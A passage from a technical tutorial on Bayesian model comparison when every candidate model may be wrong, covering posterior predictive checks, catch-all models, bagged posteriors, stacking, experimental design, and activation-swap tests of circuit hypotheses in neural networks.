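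Model recovery needs no real data, so the analyst can run it first and change the design if the procedure can't identify the candidate that generated the simulated data at a realistic noise level. But even perfect recovery is no evidence that the list of candidates is complete. A harder test simulates data from altered candidates, for example with saturation added, and counts how often the selected model still has the right connections. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes a related framework, meta-uncertainty, which uses simulated data sets to judge whether a model comparison would replicate.

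A posterior predictive check tests the model that won the comparison. The analyst draws parameter values from that model's posterior, simulates a data set with each, and checks whether the real data's value of a test statistic is typical of the simulated values. The result can depend entirely on which statistic the analyst chooses.

The component in the earlier example succeeds on every one-word name and fails on every two-word name. After 80 successes on 100 prompts, candidate B, which allows any single success rate, won. Data sets simulated from the fitted B contain about 79 successes on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, so B passes a check on the total. B fails a second check, which counts successes on only the twenty two-word names. The simulations average about 16 and the real data have none, a result that fewer than one simulated data set in 100 billion would match. The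 second check reveals the error, but only an analyst who already suspected that name length mattered would have run it.

*An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a failed check can also come from inaccurate fitting, and that passing a check is not enough to validate a model. Checks tend to be lenient because they test the parameters on the same data used to fit them. Boutet and Baillet reduce this problem by fitting one feature of the signal and testing another. A check also covers only the conditions in the data, so the false gating candidate in the tanh example would pass at the four settings used to fit it.

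### Detecting misspecification in simulation-based inference

Misspecification is more dangerous in simulation-based inference, which trains a neural network on simulated data, as in the epidemic and diffusion MRI studies. According to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), if the model is wrong, a sampling algorithm that converges still returns the correct posterior under that model. But a trained network given data unlike its simulations can return a result that doesn't correspond to any Bayesian update.

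*Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) recommends first checking whether each summary statistic of the real data falls within the simulated range. This check can miss values that are each within range but never occur together in the simulations. A more thorough test, which Chatha and colleagues applied to epidemic models, rejects a candidate if the real data have unusually low evidence under it. Such tests are weak against flexible candidates. Candidate B is the extreme case because it makes every count of successes equally probable, so no count can be unusual.

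Chatha and colleagues also review two earlier approaches. Ward and colleagues explicitly estimated the gap between simulated and real statistics, which requires an assumption about the form of the error. Schmitt and colleagues measured a distance between simulated and real samples, which is noisy unless many independent data sets are available. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) uses the same kind of distance and sets the threshold for correction on held-out simulations, so that the analyst controls the rate of false alarms. In its experiments, contamination too small to cross the threshold went uncorrected and made the estimates worse.

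Misspecification can also make the estimated Bayes factor inaccurate. In *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared a model in which two groups of measurements have equal means with one in which the means differ. They then shifted the groups so far apart that neither model was realistic. Networks that estimated the evidence or the model probabilities directly gave inaccurate Bayes factors. Their remedy improves the estimate but leaves both models wrong. It uses the fact that the prior times the likelihood, divided by the posterior, equals the evidence at every parameter setting. Training the network to keep this ratio constant doesn't require knowing the true parameters, so it can use real data. The training helped most when the likelihood had a formula, although some bias remained for the most extreme data.

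### Removing the winner and adding a catch-all

Another test removes the winner and recalculates the probabilities. This takes no new fits, because deleting a candidate only rescales the probabilities of the others. If the next candidate now has a probability near one, removing the winner has only transferred the near-certainty to another candidate.

A catch-all is a flexible candidate that describes no particular mechanism. It measures how much structure in the data the named candidates miss.

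Suppose a fair coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Each named candidate fixes the probability of heads at a single value, and the catch-all has a uniform prior over all probabilities from 0 to 1.

| Named candidates | Winner among them | Lead over the next (nats) | Catch-all's lead over the winner (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.55, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.5 | 5.0 | −3.2 |
| 0.55, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.55 | 15.4 | 1.8 |
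| 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6 | 66.8 | 17.2 |

The winner's lead grows as the candidates get worse. Removing the true candidate moves certainty to the candidate at 0.55, and removing that one moves it to the candidate at 0.6. Because this happens whether or not the original winner was true, removing the winner can't detect misspecification. The test is still useful for showing an analyst that a probability of 0.99 doesn't measure fit. In simulations, Klinger and colleagues found the same shift in certainty after removing the true circuit.

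The catch-all is more informative. It trails the true candidate because of its flexibility, but beats the 0.6 candidate by a wide margin. Its lead of 1.8 nats over 0.55 is too small to be decisive. After 10,000 tosses, half of them heads, that lead would be about 46 nats.

For more complicated data, the catch-all could be a Gaussian process, which can fit almost any smooth curve. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* describes a proposal by Li and Dunson that uses such a reference model in place of the unknown truth and weights each candidate $k$ in proportion to

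$$\exp\big(-n\,\mathrm{KL}_k\big),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_k$ is the candidate's estimated divergence from the reference and $n$ is the number of observations. These weights still become extreme as $n$ grows, so the divergences are worth reporting as well. Take the two circuit hypotheses with mean squared errors of 0.49 and 0.50. If a flexible regression on the same inputs achieves 0.05 on held-out prompts, both circuits miss most of the predictable structure, and the difference of 0.01 between them hardly matters.

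An analyst studying an artificial network doesn't need an approximate reference, because they can run the network itself on any input. Measuring a circuit's error on enough inputs therefore serves the same purpose as a catch-all. In a brain, the analyst doesn't know how much of the remaining error is noise, and a catch-all gives at least a rough estimate.

A large lead for the catch-all shows that something is missing without identifying it. Analysts can try to fill the gap by widening the set. Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, expand a wrong model by exponential tilting, which multiplies its probabilities by an adjustable correction factor. Gloeckler and colleagues combine components from a library and let the analyst change the prior preference for simple models without retraining. After a day's training on a library of 30 functions, which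 allows about a billion combinations, their method predicted nearly as well as the noise permitted, but its predictions got worse with larger libraries. Widening the set helps if the analyst thought to include the kind of part that is missing, as when Klinger and colleagues added an unknown error rate to every circuit.

### Bagged posteriors

Huggins and Miller address the overconfidence that arises when several wrong candidates fit about equally well. Instead of calculating the posterior once, they average it over resampled data sets:

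1. Draw $M$ observations at random from the original $N$, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate each candidate's posterior probability from those $M$ observations.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Average each candidate's probabilities.

If a candidate wins only because of a few accidental observations, it will lose in many of the resamples, and its average will be well below one.

When two candidates are equally wrong and the data set is large, the ordinary posterior puts nearly all its probability on one of them by chance. If $M=N$, each candidate's bagged probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If $M$ grows more slowly than $N$ but faster than $\sqrt N$, this probability converges to one half, as one would hope.

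The theorem also covers near-ties, in which the better candidate's average lead is $\eta$ times the lead's standard deviation. If $c$ is the limit of $M/N$, the better candidate's bagged probability behaves like

$$\Phi(\sqrt c\,W),\qquad W\sim\mathcal N(\eta,1),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. At $\eta=2$, where the ordinary posterior picks the worse candidate in about one data set in fifty, the formula with $M=N$ gives the better candidate a bagged probability below 0.1 in about 5 data sets in 10,000. (The paper's own figure is lower, at fewer than 7 in 100,000.)

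Huggins and Miller tested bagging on DNA and protein data from thirteen whale species and a hippopotamus, using five models of evolution. For each model, they found the set of evolutionary trees that held 99% of the posterior probability. Under the ordinary posterior, the simplest model's set had at most 0.2% overlap with any other model's, so its results contradicted theirs. With bagging, every pair of sets overlapped, typically by 30% to 50%. When they split the genetic data in half, bagging also made the results from the two halves more consistent.

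Bagging can make the answers more consistent while leaving them wrong. In one of their simulations, only the fifth of ten correlated predictors affected the outcome, through its cube. The candidates allowed linear effects of at most two predictors. In large samples, the ordinary posterior concentrated on predictors 2 and 3 in about half of the data sets and on 7 and 8 in the rest. Bagging with resamples as large as the data set ($M=N$) spread the probability over the same four predictors, none of which affected the outcome. Much smaller resamples shifted some probability towards predictors 4, 5 and 6. Bagging doesn't help when nearly every resample favours the same wrong candidate, as in the tanh example.

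They recommend $M=N^{0.95}$ by default, or $N^{0.75}$ when misspecification is probably serious and data are plentiful. The method takes about a hundred times as much computation and gives slightly more cautious probabilities when one candidate is true. The theory also assumes independent observations. Successive fMRI measurements are not independent, so an analyst using DCM would do better to resample people than time points. For a language model, the equivalent is to resample sentence templates instead of individual prompts.

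The resamples also provide a test. For a chosen parameter, let $v$ be the ordinary posterior variance and $v^*$ the bagged variance with $M=N$. The mismatch index is

$$\mathcal I=1-\frac{2v}{v^*}.$$

*Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2019) explains that $v^*$ combines the uncertainty the model assumes with the actual variation between data sets. If the model is right, the two are equal in large samples, so $v^*=2v$ and the index is zero. A positive index indicates overconfidence.

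In an example from *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2023), the data have a standard deviation of 5, but the model assumes 1. Across six simulated data sets of 100 observations each, five of the six ordinary 95% intervals missed the true mean, while all six bagged intervals contained it. Here $v$ is 0.01 and $v^*$ is about 0.26, so the index is 0.92.

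A low index is weaker evidence. In the whale study, the index was 0.23 for the simplest DNA model and 0.84 for the most flexible one. Huggins and Miller think 0.23 understates the problem.

### Stacking

Stacking drops the assumption that one candidate is true. It combines their predictions, with weights $w_k$ that maximize

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_k w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k),$$

where $y_{-i}$ is all the data except observation $i$. Each candidate therefore has to predict observations that did not help to fit it. The weights are at least zero and sum to one, but they need not settle on a single candidate as the data accumulate.

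In an example from *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidates are normal distributions with the same variance and means of 1 to 8. The posterior concentrates on the candidate with mean 3, while stacking finds a weighted combination that predicts better in all but very small samples. No combination can match the true distribution exactly. For example, giving the candidates with means 3 and 4 weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produces the right mean but a variance of 1.24 instead of 1.

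Adding a duplicate of one candidate leaves the stacked prediction unchanged, but in an ordinary comparison it doubles that candidate's share of the prior. Stacking is also less sensitive to the priors on parameters. In a simulation with fifteen nested regressions, the largest of which was true, held-out prediction identified the true model in large samples, but model evidence did not, because of those priors. Stacking weights are unstable with very little data, and the paper's approximation to held-out prediction was poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

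Bagging and stacking both improve the answer when a fair coin lands heads 5,050 times in 10,000 tosses and the only candidates are 0.4 and 0.6:

| Method | Weight on 0.6 | Predicted probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | practically 1 | 0.60 |
| Bagging, resamples of 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Bagging, resamples of 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Stacking | 0.525 | 0.505 |

Stacking predicts almost perfectly, but like bagging, it only divides the weight between two biased coins. Taken literally, the weights mean that someone picks one of the two coins at random before each toss. An analyst couldn't distinguish this from a single, nearly fair coin by looking at the tosses, but would have the wrong mechanism. Likewise, a stacking weight of 0.525 for a circuit would help predict the network's behavior, but wouldn't imply that the network uses that circuit 52.5% of the time.

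### Choosing the next intervention

New experiments can expose errors that reweighting can't. A standard way to choose an experiment $\xi$ is to maximize its expected information gain:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi)=\sum_k p(M_k)\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(y\mid M_k,\xi)\,\|\,p(y\mid\xi)\big].$$

Here $p(y\mid\xi)$ is the average of the candidates' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. The gain equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about which candidate is true. It is zero if all candidates predict the same result and grows as their predictions diverge.

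Take the network that adds three numbers, with four equally probable hypotheses about the units $L$. They hold $a+b$, $b+c$ or the total, or they play no part. The original input is (1, 2, 3), and the analyst can choose the source input for the swap. If each hypothesis predicts a definite output, the gains are:

| Source input | $a+b$ | $b+c$ | Total | No part | Expected gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
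| (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 1.04 |
| (4, 5, 7) | 12 | 13 | 16 | 6 | 1.39 |

Changing one number in the source separates all four hypotheses in a single test.

The analyst should write down each hypothesis's prediction before running the test. Suppose the output is 10, which no hypothesis predicted. If the likelihood gives every mismatch the same small probability, the posterior stays at one quarter for each hypothesis, and the analyst can tell that all four failed only by comparing the output with the written predictions. Refitting can hide such a failure when candidates have free parameters, as it did for the gating candidate in the tanh example.

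The formula assumes that one candidate is true, so an experiment scores no higher for exposing a missing one. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes that all such methods use a model to predict the outcomes of possible experiments, so a wrong model can mislead the choice. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) chooses the experiment with the best worst-case result when the true system may differ from the model by a limited amount. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the likelihood with a loss function that is less sensitive to errors in the model. In its tests, this method did about as well as the standard one when the model was right and tended to do better when it was wrong. Neither method generates a new candidate mechanism, so it also makes sense to run some tests on randomly chosen inputs.

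This kind of search is much easier in an artificial network. With numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of original and source. The analyst can use simple arithmetic to calculate every hypothesis's prediction for every pair, then run the network only on the best pairs. Each test starts from the same state and needs no repeats. In a brain, every trial takes time, noise makes repetition necessary, and the animal learns or tires between trials. Stimulation also usually reaches unintended cells.

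### States that never normally occur

An analyst who can set any activation to any value can create combinations that no input produces, and may then reject a correct account of $L$. Suppose $L$ does hold $a+b$, but a second group of units records whether $a+b$ is greater than 9, and later layers use that group to determine whether to carry a ten. The analyst swaps $L$ from the source (8, 6, 7) into a run on (1, 2, 3). $L$ now holds 14, while the second group still indicates a sum of at most 9. No input produces this combination, so training never shaped the network's response to it. The hypothesis predicts 14 + 3 = 17, but the network might output 7 because it fails to carry the ten.

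An abnormal state can also make a wrong hypothesis pass, for instance by activating a backup component that is normally inactive. Maximizing information gain can increase both risks, because candidates often disagree most at extreme settings.

Copying activations from real inputs avoids impossible values in $L$, but it can still create impossible combinations of $L$ with the rest of the network. To look for such combinations, the analyst can compare the activations after the swap with a large sample from ordinary inputs, using the kind of outlier score that detects unrealistic data in simulation-based inference. In the adding network, the analyst could also swap both groups of units together. If the output changes from 7 to 17, the conflict between the groups caused the failure, and the hypothesis about $L$ needs another variable for the carried ten.
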